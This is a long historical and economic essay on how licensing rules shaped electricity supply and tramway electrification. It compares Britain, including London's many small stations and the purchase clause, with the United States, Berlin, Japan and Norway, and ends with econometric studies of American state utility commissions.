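In 1890 the company applied to supply most of the rest of London, but few local authorities consented, and it gained only one parish and part of another. That spring the Board removed the ban on supply outside a district from its model order. According to Hansard, it did this for local authorities but refused companies the same freedom.

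Marindin's decision was only one reason Deptford failed. In November 1890 a fire at the Grosvenor Gallery substation left customers without electricity for two months. Ferranti left in 1891, another fire damaged the high-voltage cable in 1892, and a receiver took over the company in 1894. The objectors had been right about the risk of relying on one station and one long main.

The station was also far too big for the demand of its decade. The other suppliers in central London sold 42.3 million kWh in 1900–01, an average of about 4,800 kilowatts. At a load factor of 15 to 20 per cent, their combined peak was roughly 24,000 to 32,000 kilowatts. Ferranti's 150,000 horsepower equals about 112,000 kilowatts, more than three times that peak. So even with every customer in central London, most of Deptford's capacity would have stood idle until well after 1900.

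London instead got too many small stations. By 1897, 22 stations served an area of less than six square miles. The alternating-current suppliers used three different frequencies (the number of times the current reverses and returns each second) and the direct-current suppliers used four different voltages, so neighbouring stations could not easily share power. William Preece, the Post Office's chief engineer, told a parliamentary committee in 1898 that four or five large stations could serve the whole of London.

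The companies had little reason to change this. In 1900–01 the Westminster company kept 38.6 per cent of its revenue as profit, and its franchise ran until 1931. A merger or a change of area needed a special Act of Parliament. Around 1912 London had 38 public supply stations and New York, with a similar population, had nine. Two of the New York stations had a combined capacity of 220,000 kilowatts, while few London stations had more than 10,000 each.

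New York's companies had also needed local franchises, so the need for local permission cannot by itself explain the difference. London's problem was that it had dozens of local governments and a law that kept companies within their boundaries. Other London utilities were able to operate across those boundaries. Two companies had bought up most of the gas supply by 1912. The London Hydraulic Power Company, which pumped high-pressure water through the streets to drive lifts and cranes, ran a single network from Rotherhithe to Kensington. Its mains grew from 7 miles in 1883 to 76 in 1895.

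### Newcastle and the companies that tried to copy it

Around Newcastle, on the north-east coast of England, one group of companies supplied about 1,400 square miles with electricity by 1916. Hughes says the region produced about a fifth of Britain's coal, a third of its iron and half of its ships. The companies sent almost all their power at the same voltage and frequency, and Hughes counts the region among the most economically supplied industrial areas in the world.

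Charles Merz, the engineer who planned much of this system, was unusually well connected. His father was a founder and director of the Newcastle supply company, and his mother's brother was a shipbuilder. Kennedy and Delargy put the region's success down to such ties between council, industry and engineers. The Newcastle company worked under the same Electric Lighting Acts as everyone else, so the law allowed a regional system, but only if many local bodies agreed, which they rarely did elsewhere. Newcastle also had shipyards and mines that used power all day, which would have kept costs down even on a smaller network.

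From 1900 Parliament tried to create regional suppliers. By 1904 it had passed twenty Acts for power companies, which could generate in bulk for a large area. To get these Acts passed, the Liberal MP Sir James Kitson helped add the Kitson Clause, which let existing suppliers stay out of the larger systems. Since the existing suppliers held the big towns, the power companies had to start with the remaining customers.

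Bloomfield follows one of them, the Yorkshire Electric Power Company, founded in 1901 with a territory of more than 1,000 square miles. Of the capital it had spent by the end of 1908, 22 per cent went on getting its Act and forming the company, and 33 per cent on the power station. West Yorkshire had 16 separate local systems when the station opened in December 1904, and all 16 were still separate in 1912.

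The Yorkshire company did better in places that had no station yet. Four towns bought its electricity in bulk and ran their own local networks, and by 1912 a subsidiary was supplying nine more areas. No new local supplier in the region built a generating station after 1904.

In 1905 Merz took a similar plan to London. His bill proposed two large stations, at Greenwich and West Ham, that would sell electricity in bulk over a wide area. The London County Council, which wanted to reorganise supply itself, opposed the bill, and a last-minute motion blocked it. When the promoters tried again in 1906, about thirty current or former members of the council were sitting in the Commons, and the bill failed. Parliament also did not pass the council's own bill that year, which sought similar powers. Lloyd George told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering.

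### What did small size cost?

The best statistical evidence on the cost of small undertakings comes from an unpublished draft by van der Werf. He collected the 1919–20 accounts of 274 undertakings, 77 of them companies and 197 run by councils. He then used a regression to estimate how operating cost per kWh varied with each of sales, load factor and ownership, holding the others constant.

| Median undertaking, 1919–20 | Companies | Councils |
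|---|---|---|
| Population served | 26,000 | 55,000 |
| Electricity sold in a year | 0.9 million kWh | 3.2 million kWh |
| Load factor | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Operating cost per kWh | 2.99d. | 1.83d. |

Councils had much lower costs on average, but they also served the bigger towns and had more industrial customers. The next table uses van der Werf's estimates to separate the effect of ownership from these advantages. It gives the predicted cost for each kind of owner, first with the typical company's sales and load factor and then with the typical council's.

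| Predicted cost per kWh | Typical company's sales and load factor | Typical council's sales and load factor |
|---|---|---|
| Company as owner | 3.25d. | 2.52d. |
| Council as owner | 2.73d. | 2.33d. |

Serving the council's market would have cut a company's cost by 0.73d., and serving the company's market would have raised a council's cost by 0.40d. The actual gap between their costs was 1.16d., so sales and load factor explain between a third and almost two-thirds of it. Van der Werf puts the share at about 80 per cent, but that figure comes from comparing 3.25d. with 2.33d., a difference that includes the effect of ownership.

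Load factor mattered more than size. About 0.50d. of the 0.73d. saving came from the higher load factor and about 0.22d. from selling more electricity. A small district could therefore be expensive partly because it had only one kind of customer, such as households that all lit their lamps in the evening.

By van der Werf's estimates, a company's cost per kWh fell until it sold about 25 million kWh a year, nearly thirty times what the typical company sold. At that size it would have spent about 1.2d. less per kWh than the typical company with the same load factor. The exact turning point is not reliable, because only nine companies in the sample sold more than 10 million kWh. Councils gained less from size. At sales of 7.9 million kWh, their costs were about 8 per cent higher than the companies'.

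The sample includes nearly three-quarters of the country's council undertakings but only a quarter of its companies, and it leaves out some of the largest companies because their accounts were incomplete. Councils were also concentrated in northern England and Scotland, where costs seem to have been lower. Both problems make councils look better than they were. Operating costs also exclude the return on the money invested in plant, which is the cost per unit that a low load factor raises most.

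Van der Werf also tested whether undertakings closer to a compulsory purchase had different costs, and found no effect. This is weak evidence about the clause, because only seven of the 274 had received their orders before 1889, and nearly all the others had at least twelve years left. If the clause mainly discouraged spending in the last few years before a purchase, hardly any undertaking had reached that point.

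### From the 1919 Act to the national grid

The First World War made the small districts a national issue, because factories needed more power and neighbouring systems could not share it. In a 1917 report for the Ministry of Reconstruction, Merz argued that Britain could not keep its industrial position without regional supply. By then London had about 70 generating stations, ten frequencies and 24 voltages.

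In 1918 a committee under Sir Archibald Williamson proposed district boards that could buy power stations compulsorily and concentrate generation in the best ones. The House of Lords removed that power from the resulting bill, so the Electricity Commissioners created by the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1919 had to rely on persuasion, with limited success. Supporters tried and failed to restore the compulsory powers in 1920 and 1921.

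A second committee, under Lord Weir, reported in 1926, and Parliament then created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid of 132,000-volt lines. Merz's firm had forecast that the grid would cut the cost of generating electricity by 42 per cent between 1925 and 1932. Generating made up about three-quarters of operating costs in van der Werf's sample, so that saving would have cut operating costs by about a third. But the forecast came from engineers who wanted the grid, and newer machines would have produced some of the saving under any system.

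The planners chose 50 cycles a second as the national frequency and estimated that converting the systems that ran at other frequencies would cost £10.5 million. By 1930 the estimate for north-east England alone had reached £9 million, because Merz's own system there ran at 40 cycles. It was the best regional network in the country but the most expensive to convert, and its suppliers and industrial customers objected. The government eventually paid for much of the work from unemployment relief funds.

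Builders completed the grid in 1934, about thirty years after the Yorkshire station opened and Merz proposed his London scheme. It would be unfair to blame local control for all thirty years, because Bavaria's regional network began carrying power only in 1924, and Hughes calls the British grid the first national system in the world. The grid did not reorganise local distribution, and about 560 separate undertakings remained when the government nationalised them in 1948.

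### Trams and the 21-year clause

Parliament had copied electricity's purchase clause from section 43 of the *Tramways Act 1870*, so tram companies faced the same 21-year term and the same kind of price. To approve a purchase, at least two-thirds of the council's members had to be present and vote, so a large minority could stop it by staying away.

Companies built horse tramways despite the clause. Before 1870 every line needed its own Act of Parliament, and few opened. Buckley (1987), in *A Study in the Decline of the British Street Tramway Industry*, finds that real growth began only with the 1870 Act. By 1890 Britain had 948 miles of track and 27,719 tram horses. Investors would accept a 21-year term for a technology that earned money from the start, which fits Gordon's explanation of why the same clause was harder on electric light.

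The clause became a serious obstacle when the technology changed. Companies that received their powers in the early 1870s faced purchase from 1891, three years after Frank Sprague's electric line opened in Richmond, Virginia. A company that spent £100 on electrifying a line and wanted a 6 per cent return would need to earn about £15 a year if it had five years left and the equipment would then be worth half its cost. With a fresh 21-year term, it would need only £8.50 a year, even if the equipment were worth nothing at the end. Local Transport History's *Tramways in Britain 1807-1960* says that companies invested little as the purchase date approached and let many systems run down.

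| Tramway | Owner at the time | First electric service |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | company | 1895 |
| Liverpool | council, from 1897 | 1898 |
| Glasgow | council | 1898 |
| London United (west London) | company | 1901 |
| London County Council | council, from 1895–99 | 1903 |

Liverpool began electrifying its trams soon after the council bought them. According to Grace's Guide's *Liverpool Corporation Tramways*, the council bought the trams in 1897, ran its first electric service in November 1898 and took about five years to electrify the system. *Progressive Strategies of Municipal Trading*, a study of London's trams, cites the historian John McKay's finding that Glasgow's trams made enough money in their first eight years under the council to pay for electrification, new track and writing off the horse-drawn equipment. By 1911 local authorities ran 90 per cent of the tram track in the United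 Kingdom.

The same clause that discouraged companies from electrifying also let councils take over cheaply and do it themselves. McKay notes that many cities in continental Europe, though not in France, also turned to municipal ownership to electrify their trams. American cities mostly left the job to private companies, which moved faster.

In London the change of owner itself caused delay. The franchise term on four and a half miles of line in north London ended in August 1892. The county council had already voted to buy the line, but it argued with the owner about the price until 1895. The 1870 Act also banned councils from running trams, and the London council did not get the power to do so until 1896. By then the Moderates, who opposed municipal trams, narrowly controlled the council, and later that year it leased its northern lines to a company until 1910. The lease allowed electric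 experiments on three to five miles of track.

The Progressives, who favoured municipal trams, won control in 1898 and took over a large company's lines the following January. They chose to run the current through a channel under the road because they did not want overhead wires in central London. This cost more, and they had to negotiate it with forty local authorities. The first electric line opened in 1903.

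In 1898 one councillor, Joseph Allen Baker, estimated how much London was losing by not electrifying its trams. Its horse trams cost 10d. per car-mile to run and took in 12d., while New York's electric trams cost 5d. to run. He calculated that at New York's costs, London's trams would make £875,000 a year instead of £250,000. His estimate was probably too high, since he assumed that London could match New York's costs and left out the cost of conversion. Still, it suggests that each year of delay was expensive.

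People in the business, such as Whyte in *Electricity in Locomotion* (1911), blamed the law. Whyte thought that legislation had "delayed and hampered progress" on tramways, and still found electric traction conspicuously under-developed in Britain. He wanted looser rules, but admitted that investors had suffered many disappointments and might not come back. London Transport Museum's *London's electric trams and trolleybuses* gives two other reasons for the slow start, a shortage of funding and local authorities' dislike of having their streets dug up for the conversion.

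Ten years passed between the Richmond line and the first electric services in Liverpool and Glasgow. The purchase clause cannot explain the whole gap, because the Bristol company electrified a line in 1895 under the same Act, and any British company would have needed a year or two to judge the American system. A delay from the clause of perhaps three to six years in the large cities fits the dates better, though nobody has measured it directly.

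Because trams came late, power stations also lacked daytime customers in the 1890s. Even when the trams came, London's suppliers gained little from them, because the county council built its own 40,000-horsepower station at Greenwich, which opened in 1906. New York's electric railways also generated their own power, but the city's public stations were already large. In London, the council's tramway station was bigger than almost any that served the public.

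## How did other countries license electricity supply, and what followed?

The United States and Germany, which had both pulled ahead of Britain by 1890, also required electricity suppliers to get permission. Some of their terms were tougher than the British ones, and Berlin's terms would probably have cost an investor more than Britain's purchase clause did. Britain was unusual mainly in how its rules fitted together and how hard they were to change.

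The table compares the British terms of 1882 with four others. Japanese cities signed very different contracts, so the Japanese column gives only the common pattern. The Norwegian column covers permission to use a waterfall, not a street, and takes some details from the law as Parliament later amended it.

| | Britain, 1882 | New York, 1881 | Berlin, 1884 | Japanese cities, from 1905 | Norway, 1917 |
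|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | Board of Trade and Parliament | City aldermen | City government | City, by contract | National government |
| Area | One local district | City streets, alongside rivals | About 800 metres around one point | The city | One waterfall |
| Duration | Indefinite, but the council could buy after 21 years | Perpetual | City could take over after 10 years | Often about 20 years | Up to 60 years |
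| Duty to supply | Anyone who would pay | Practically none | Anyone who signed for three years | Varied | Up to 10% of power to local authorities |
| Fee | Deposit or security only | 1 cent per foot of underground cable | 10% of gross income, 25% of profit | Usually a share of profit | Yearly fees |
| End of term | Council could buy the plant without goodwill | Nothing | City could take over | City could often buy or renew | Everything passed to the state free |

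### American cities

New York City asked the least of its electric companies. Wilcox, who ran the franchise bureau of New York's utility commission, described the city's electric franchises in *Municipal Franchises* (1910) as perpetual "with practically no conditions attached". The Board of Aldermen charged Edison's company a cent a foot, but even that charge ended a few years later, when the companies had to put their wires into shared underground conduits.

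In 1887 the aldermen granted a batch of franchises in a single resolution, asking in return for one free street lamp for every fifty arc lamps the companies supplied to private customers. By 1910 the companies could argue that they owed no free lamps because they sold only current and no longer supplied lamps. In Queens, the highway commissioners of one town had given away permanent rights over an area larger than Manhattan. Some villages on Staten Island had bargained for free light in public buildings, including churches, but the churches of Tottenville began to claim it only after 1907, when the new state commission drew attention to the old clause.

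By 1909 Duluth, Cedar Rapids and Columbus had reserved a right to buy the electric company's plant, and Wichita took a share of net profits above a fixed percentage. In Massachusetts, by contrast, local officials issued permits with no fixed term and normally no conditions on prices. The chairman of the state's lighting board thought the law obliged them to allow reasonable routes for electric lines, so a Massachusetts town had less power to refuse than a British council did after 1888.

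American cities could also refuse permission to electric companies. In June 1885, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mayor Smith's First Veto*, Philadelphia's mayor vetoed an ordinance that would have allowed more poles and wires for electric lighting. Because each city made its own decision, a company refused in one could still try another, but so could a British company facing a hostile council.

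Chicago had small franchise districts, as London did. In an 1894 case, the Appellate Court of Illinois described two neighbouring companies there. The Hyde Park company had a power house east of State Street, and the Mutual company, to the west, had no generating plant. In June that year, Hyde Park agreed to deliver current to Mutual along State Street for a fixed monthly price. A small district was therefore less of a handicap if neighbours could trade. British companies had less room to trade because the Board of Trade had refused in 1890 to let them supply outside their own districts.

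Wilcox criticized how cities granted franchises. In his account, towns first welcomed franchise seekers as public benefactors. High profits then attracted bribery, and citizens responded by demanding payment for franchises, lower rates, better service and finally municipal ownership. Applicants often drafted their own franchises, and aldermen negotiated without expert advice. Bribery makes the American terms hard to compare with those in other countries, because a franchise that legally cost a cent a foot may have cost much more in practice.

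Wilcox also thought that cities should stop granting permanent rights. His ideal franchise had no fixed term, but the city could buy the plant at any time for a reasonable valuation that left out the value of the franchise. If the city bought before the business was paying its way, it would add a bonus above cost. Apart from the bonus, this is close to the purchase clause that British companies hated. The bonus would have addressed Gordon's complaint that investors carried all the risk of the lean early years. Wilcox was writing about an established industry, though, and his terms might have looked much less attractive in 1882.

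### Berlin's contract

Berlin bargained much harder. Under an agreement of February 1884, the German Edison Company could lay cables within about 800 metres of a point in the city centre and had to supply every customer there who signed a three-year contract, according to Hauser's *Bewag AG*, a history of the city's supply company. Vattenfall's *Berlin electrified (Bewag)* gives the district's area as two square kilometres, which matches that radius. According to Li, the city gave the company a monopoly there. In return, the city approved the company's prices, took a share of both income and profit, and kept the right to take over after ten years.

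The German Edison Company probably accepted these terms because it expected to earn its money from making the equipment. It put the franchise into a subsidiary and kept the manufacturing business, which was more profitable. A later agreement obliged the subsidiary to buy all its machinery from the parent. The subsidiary could therefore be a poor investment by itself and still be worth owning, much as an Edison licence in a small American town was worth more to the people selling the dynamos.

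The subsidiary started badly. Its first station opened in August 1885 with a capacity of 540 kilowatts and 28 customers. Vattenfall says that a connection cost 250 marks, the meter cost up to 40 marks a year, and each kilowatt-hour cost 80 pfennigs. The price per kilowatt-hour was about 9½d., slightly more than Edison's maximum price in London, and a Berlin worker earned only about 25 pfennigs an hour. The company survived because its parent put in more money, and Deutsche Bank helped the parent in 1887. A struggling supply company in London had no comparable backer at that time, because the Brush crash had ruined the equipment makers' credit.

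The city and the company rewrote their agreement several times. In 1888 the city let the company expand and build two more stations, but ended its exclusive right to wire houses. A further agreement in 1899 let the city end the contract on 1 October 1915 and make the company remove its cables from the streets. That was harsher than the British clause, which required a council that wanted the company out to pay for the plant.

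By 1906 the approaching date had become a problem. The company told the city that it needed to spend about 40 million marks on expansion and could not recover the money by 1915. It had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports the claim. Recovering 40 million marks over nine years, even without interest, would have taken about 4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of the company's revenue.

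The city and the company settled in December 1906. In 1915 the city would have to either continue the contract or buy the plant at its book or appraised value. The company agreed to write off its plant faster after 1915, which would make a later purchase cheaper. Its cable network grew from 4,660 kilometres in mid-1906 to 6,161 in mid-1910. The network might have grown without the new terms, since demand was rising, but the company would have been taking a much bigger risk.

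In October 1915 Berlin bought the company for 132 million marks, about £6.5 million at the pre-war exchange rate. By then the company had signed contracts to supply suburbs and rural districts all round the city. Its territory had grown from two square kilometres in 1884 to roughly 3,000 by about 1912.

### Japan before and after municipal contracts

Japan comes closest to a case of electrification without franchises. Tokyo Electric Light, founded in 1883, and the first companies in Osaka, Kobe, Kyoto and Nagoya all started business without one. Li explains that Japanese cities didn't yet have the institutions and laws needed to grant franchises. Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto could not elect their own mayors until 1898, and Japanese law was unclear about who owned the public roads or who could charge for their use.

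Kyoto could have copied the European model in 1889, when Kyoto Electric Light offered to lease the city's new hydroelectric station in return for a monopoly of its power. The city could have checked prices, taken part of the firm's income and, under certain conditions, bought the firm out. The council rejected the offer and ran the station itself, selling power to factories while the company sold light to homes. The city's station lost money until 1897.

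Japan's national government regulated electricity before its cities did. It issued safety rules after a fire at the parliament building in 1890, which people blamed on an electric cable, and from 1896 it required new suppliers to get its approval. Neither ordinance dealt with prices or monopoly. In 1900 Kyoto sent a delegation to Europe, which spent 61 days studying how Berlin was run and concluded that Japanese cities should regulate their utilities too.

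The small city of Sasebo signed Japan's first electricity franchise in 1905. Osaka followed in 1906, after three years of argument with a company that had already been wiring the city for 16 years when the talks began. Two leading law professors thought the city had no authority to impose terms on a business that was already running. Twelve cities had contracts by 1919. The cities mainly wanted payment, as the Japanese name "compensation contract" shows. But Tokyo's contract provided for neither payment nor price control, because the city planned to compete with the private companies itself.

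Electric light spread rapidly in the years of that competition. Tokyo's municipal and private suppliers fought a price war from 1910 to 1917, and Kyoto's from 1910 to 1915. Between 1909 and 1917, the share of households with electricity rose from 22.6 to 78.6 per cent in Tokyo and from 13.8 to 97.7 per cent in Kyoto. Li attributes the growth to the price wars. But Japan was also building some of the world's highest-voltage transmission lines before the First World War, which brought in cheap hydroelectric power, so competition may not be the only cause.

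By 1909 Tokyo had had an electric company for 26 years, always without a franchise, but more than three-quarters of its homes still had no electricity. Freedom from local terms was not enough to connect most people.

National law then undid the municipal contracts. In 1919 Parliament passed a Road Law that made public roads state property and left cities to manage them as the state's agents. The next year Osaka's company declared its contract void after the city had refused its request for higher prices, and the city settled the dispute by buying the company in 1923. When Sasebo tried to buy its supplier in 1924, the company refused to sell and the city had to sue.

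A 1931 revision of Japan's electricity law gave the Ministry of Communications control of prices and a veto over changes of ownership. The ministry vetoed nearly all municipal purchases because it feared they would break up the regional networks. After war with China began, the government merged the whole industry between 1938 and 1943 into one generating company and nine distributors under its control.

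British councils could buy out electricity suppliers, and many did, which kept supply areas small. The Japanese ministry stopped councils from doing this to avoid the same result. However, Japan had already connected most homes in its largest cities by the time of the 1931 law, so the change can't explain those connections.

### Norway's waterfalls

Norwegian law let private people own rivers and waterfalls, and around 1900 foreign investors began looking for falls to buy. Tonne (1983), in *Energy Policy*, describes the alarm this caused in a country that had just become independent of Sweden. Many owners did not know what their falls were worth. In April 1906 the government wrote a bill within days, and Parliament passed it in June. The law, soon called the "panic act", required anyone who wanted to acquire a waterfall to get permission, known as a concession.

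After years of argument, Norway's parliament passed a permanent law in December 1917. It limited private companies to concessions of at most sixty years. When a concession ended, the waterfall, dams, tunnels, power station and machinery all passed to the state without compensation. Norwegians called this rule *hjemfall*, or reversion. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1918.

The Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's English text of Norway's *Industrial Licensing Act* (1917), which includes later amendments, gives a company five years to start building and five more to finish. The company must also hand over the station in full working order. This addresses the problem that ruined many British horse tramways as their purchase dates approached. Municipalities can hold a concession indefinitely. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Application* later challenged the rule that private companies must surrender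 their plants without compensation, in a case against Norway before the EFTA Court.

The first laws did not stop companies from applying. Arbeidsdepartementet's *Meddelte vasdragskoncessioner* (1915), a Norwegian ministry's list of the permits, has at least 29 entries for the three and a half years from April 1906. The first dates from 10 May 1906, a month after the government introduced its bill. Using a permit could take years. A later volume of *Meddelte vassdragskonsesjoner* records that the deadline for a July 1906 permit was extended in November 1916, and that the deadline for a 1909 permit was extended in January 1917. The permits are therefore better evidence of investors' interest than of how much they built, as with the British orders of 1883.

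By Tonne's figures, Norway's electricity output under the permanent law rose from 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1920 to 10.9 billion by the Second World War, or about 12 per cent a year. By 1925 Norway made 12 per cent of the world's aluminium. Forty years after the 1917 Act, private companies still generated 36.5 per cent of the country's electricity.

Some of the growth used waterfalls that companies acquired before the Act, and Tonne admits that the reversion rule may have deterred private investors for a time. He concludes that its effect is "impossible to calculate", because Norway had no politically realistic alternative to compare it with. He was a senior official in the energy ministry, so he may have been inclined to favor the law, but he is surely right on this point.

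### Which British terms were unusual?

The purchase clause and its low price were both fairly ordinary. Berlin could take over sooner, several American and Japanese cities reserved a right to buy, and Norway paid nothing. Berlin's 1906 agreement set the price at the plant's book or appraised value, and at least one German tramway contract gave the city the poles, wires and waiting rooms on its land for free.

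The station from the earlier example, which earns £12,000 a year from the first day and is worth £200,000 at 6 per cent, shows how much the different terms would have cost an investor. For Berlin, suppose this profit is 40 per cent of revenue, close to what London's Westminster company kept in 1900–01. Revenue is then £30,000, and a 10 per cent levy takes £3,000 a year.

| Terms | What the investor loses | Cost today at 6% | Share of the station's value |
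|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1917 | Whole business after 60 years | £6,000 | 3% |
| Britain, 1888 | All but the plant after 42 years | £13,000 | 6% |
| Britain, 1882 | All but the plant after 21 years | £44,000 | 22% |
| Berlin, 1884 (levy on income only) | £3,000 every year | £50,000 | 25% |

Norway's rule sounds the harshest but costs the least, because the loss is sixty years away. Berlin's levy alone costs slightly more than the clause that British companies blamed for their failure. If the city also took a quarter of the remaining £9,000 profit, the total would reach 44 per cent, without counting the city's right to take over. Berlin's terms are less harsh than this because a company with a monopoly might have passed part of the levy on to its customers, if the city approved the prices, and because a levy on income takes little in the early years, when a company sells little.

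Britain differed more clearly in what it gave companies in exchange for the duties it imposed. Berlin imposed heavy duties but granted a monopoly in the district, and New York, which granted no monopoly, imposed almost no duties. The British Act imposed a duty to supply, a building deadline and a purchase clause, yet still let the Board of Trade license a rival in the same streets. Osaka also controlled prices without granting a monopoly, but the company there was already well established when it signed its agreement.

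Changing the terms was also harder in Britain. In 1906 the Berlin company had to persuade only one city government to change its contract, which took a few months. British companies asked for a longer term in 1884 and had to wait until 1888 for Parliament to act. Because the British terms were set in a national law, a mistake in them affected every town at once rather than a single city, but the law also spared companies from negotiating every clause with every council.

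The most lasting difference was probably in the area that companies supplied. Berlin's company started with a district smaller than most London parishes and expanded to supply a whole region by signing contracts with its neighbours. London's companies mostly stayed inside the boundaries Parliament had given them.

### What five cases can and cannot show

No comparison of five countries can measure the effect of one rule. Suppose that a country's progress, *y*, depends on a starting level *a* and on the effect of each of its rules:

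*y* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* records whether the country had a particular rule, and each *b* is the effect of that rule. Five countries give five equations. Four rules already give five unknowns, so unless two countries have identical rules, some set of effects will usually fit the results exactly, whatever they are. The first table above has six kinds of rule, and gas prices, waterfalls and the Brush crash add more unknowns.

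Countries also chose their rules partly because of how electrification was going. Norway could insist on taking the power stations because foreign companies badly wanted its waterfalls. Li notes that Japanese cities had little reason to want a share of the business until the 1910s, when electricity began to bring in steady income. In cases like these, success leads to strict rules, so a simple comparison could make the rules look helpful. The dates also matter, because investors in Norway in 1917 knew that electricity was profitable, unlike investors in Britain in 1883.

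The comparison still rules out some strong claims. Requiring a franchise cannot by itself have held Britain back, because New York and Berlin required one from the start. A city's right to take over a supplier does not always deter investors, as Berlin shows, and neither does a rule that the state will eventually take the plant without compensation. Japan before 1909 contradicts the idea that companies would have connected everyone if governments had left them alone.

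Very different regulatory systems could also lead to similar results. *Regulation between Legal Norms and Economic Reality* (Schulz, Schmoeckel and Hausman, 2014) collects comparisons of German and American regulation. In the introduction, Boris Gehlen and Günther Schulz describe how network industries developed similarly in the two countries, although the Americans regulated private companies and the Germans relied more on public ownership. This makes it unlikely that there was one correct way to license electricity supply.

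This evidence does not show that the 1882 purchase clause was harmless. Investors might have accepted a 21-year limit in Berlin, where a strong parent company backed the supplier, but refused it in London, where there had just been a crash and cheap gas was widely available. Separating the effect of a rule from the effect of its setting requires comparing places with similar settings but different rules. The American states allow such a comparison because they began regulating electricity companies at different dates.

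## Did state regulation of American utilities change prices, investment or output?

State commissions probably did not speed up American electrification. They made borrowing slightly cheaper for electric companies, but the most direct study of investment found that they led companies to build less generating plant. The evidence on prices is harder to interpret because the states that set up commissions first already had cheaper electricity than the others.

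### What a commission did

State utility commissions took over much of the control that city councils had exercised over electric companies through franchises. Massachusetts set one up in 1887, with limited powers. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin followed in 1907, and the lists in Troesken's *Regime Change and Corruption* (2006) add up to 35 states by 1920.

Other states copied the Wisconsin law. According to Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, the law let the commission turn existing franchises into "indeterminate" ones, which had no end date, though a city could end one by buying the company's assets. A new company needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" to enter a district, so the commission could protect an existing company from rivals. The commission also set prices and controlled new generating capacity and the sale of shares and bonds.

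### Why companies asked for one

In 1898 Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago Edison, proposed that states grant utilities exclusive territories and in return set their prices based on costs, according to the energy economists' association IAEE. He had good reason to accept price control, because the owners of a power station are in a weak position once they have built it.

Suppose a station cost $1 million, takes in $200,000 a year and spends $100,000 of that on fuel and wages. If the owners closed it, they could sell the equipment for $200,000 and earn $12,000 a year by investing the money at 6 per cent. A city council could therefore cut the station's revenue to about $112,000 a year before the owners would do better to close it. Economists call the other $88,000 a quasi-rent. Investors who expect a council to take it will not build the station.

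*Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) mentions many stories of cities that threatened to let in a rival unless a company paid a bribe. Between 1900 and 1909, ten states passed laws that let cities dictate prices once a company's franchise expired.

In 1900 Chicago's city council ordered the city's gas companies to cut their price from $1.00 to 75 cents per thousand cubic feet. A federal court ruled in 1904 that the council had no such power, and the state legislature gave it that power the next year. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken 1994) finds the evidence consistent with the view that the companies lobbied for a state commission to escape the council. Illinois created the commission in 1913.

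Bigger power stations made the problem worse. By 1917 a station had to produce at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach the lowest cost per unit. That was enough for about 700,000 average customers, so its owner had to sell in many towns and deal with their councils.

There are three main explanations of what commissions were for, and they predict different results.

| What commissions mainly did | Prices | Profits | Investment in plant |
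|---|---|---|---|
| Protected customers from monopoly | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Protected companies from competition ("capture") | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Protected investors from city councils ("contract") | Possibly higher | Possibly higher | Higher |

Prices alone cannot separate the last two explanations, which is why later researchers turned to investment.

### Stigler and Friedland's mistake

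George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first statistical test, *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, in 1962. It compared electricity prices in the early 1920s between states with regulatory commissions and the roughly one-third without them, allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the share of hydroelectric power. Prices in the two groups differed by less than 5 per cent, which could easily have been chance, and the result for output was similar. The findings made a great impression because most economists had assumed that regulation kept electricity prices down.

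Stigler and Friedland's estimate was also wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that the data coded states with a commission as 10 instead of 1, and that Stigler and Friedland used base-10 logarithms where they needed natural ones. Together, these errors could make an effect look about 23 times too small, so a 25 per cent price cut would look like a cut of about 1 per cent. When Peltzman corrected them, the same data implied that commissions had lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, though these estimates were still statistically weak.

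A more serious problem with the comparison is that cities still regulated electric companies in the states without commissions, so the study had no unregulated states. Data from a single period also cannot show whether a commission lowered prices or whether prices were already low when it was created.

### Jarrell's before and after

In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), Gregg Jarrell compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with states that adopted it later. Geddes reports that before regulation the early states had 45 per cent lower prices, 30 per cent lower profits and 25 per cent higher output per person than the later ones, after Jarrell allowed for differences in demand and costs. After regulation, average prices in the early states rose by 25 per cent and profits by 40 per cent. Lyon and Wilson describe the finding as prices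 falling more slowly under state regulation, so the price rise was relative to other states.

Jarrell concluded that companies wanted commissions because city competition was holding down their profits. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, similarly argues that opportunism by business and politicians, not market failure, led to regulation.

Jarrell's figures may also explain Stigler and Friedland's corrected result. Prices in the early-adopting states started at 55 per cent of those in the later-adopting states. A relative rise of 25 per cent would take them to about 69 per cent, leaving a gap of 31 per cent, which is close to the gap of about a fourth in the corrected data for the early 1920s. The two studies used different samples and controls, so the match may be partly coincidence. But a comparison of prices in the 1920s could show lower prices in the states with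 commissions even if every commission had raised them.

### The selection problem

States did not adopt commissions at random, so the early adopters might have changed differently from the others anyway. Let *E* be the price change that the early states would have had without a commission, and *L* the change in the later states over the same years. A before-and-after comparison then gives:

estimated effect = true effect + (*E* − *L*)

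The estimate is right only if *E* equals *L*, and nobody can observe *E*. Jarrell's early states are a concern because their prices began so low. Suppose electricity normally costs 6 cents, but two companies in one state start a price war and it falls to 4. The companies then merge, and the price goes back to 6. If the state happened to create a commission between the price war and the merger, the commission would seem to have raised prices by half.

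Gas prices in Chicago followed a similar course without a state commission. In the late 1880s, competition on the west side cut the price from $2.25 to $1.00. Within a few years all the city's competing companies had merged, and gas rates rose by 25 per cent. Troesken's 2006 chapter describes the same pattern in Atlanta, Baltimore, Buffalo, Cleveland and New York. So at least some of the price increase that Jarrell found might have come from the end of price wars.

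Low prices may also have caused regulation. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, re-estimated Stigler and Friedland's study over time and allowed prices and regulation to influence each other. They found that regulators tended to act when prices, and therefore profits, were falling. This supports the idea that regulators protected the companies, but also makes the effect of regulation on prices harder to measure.

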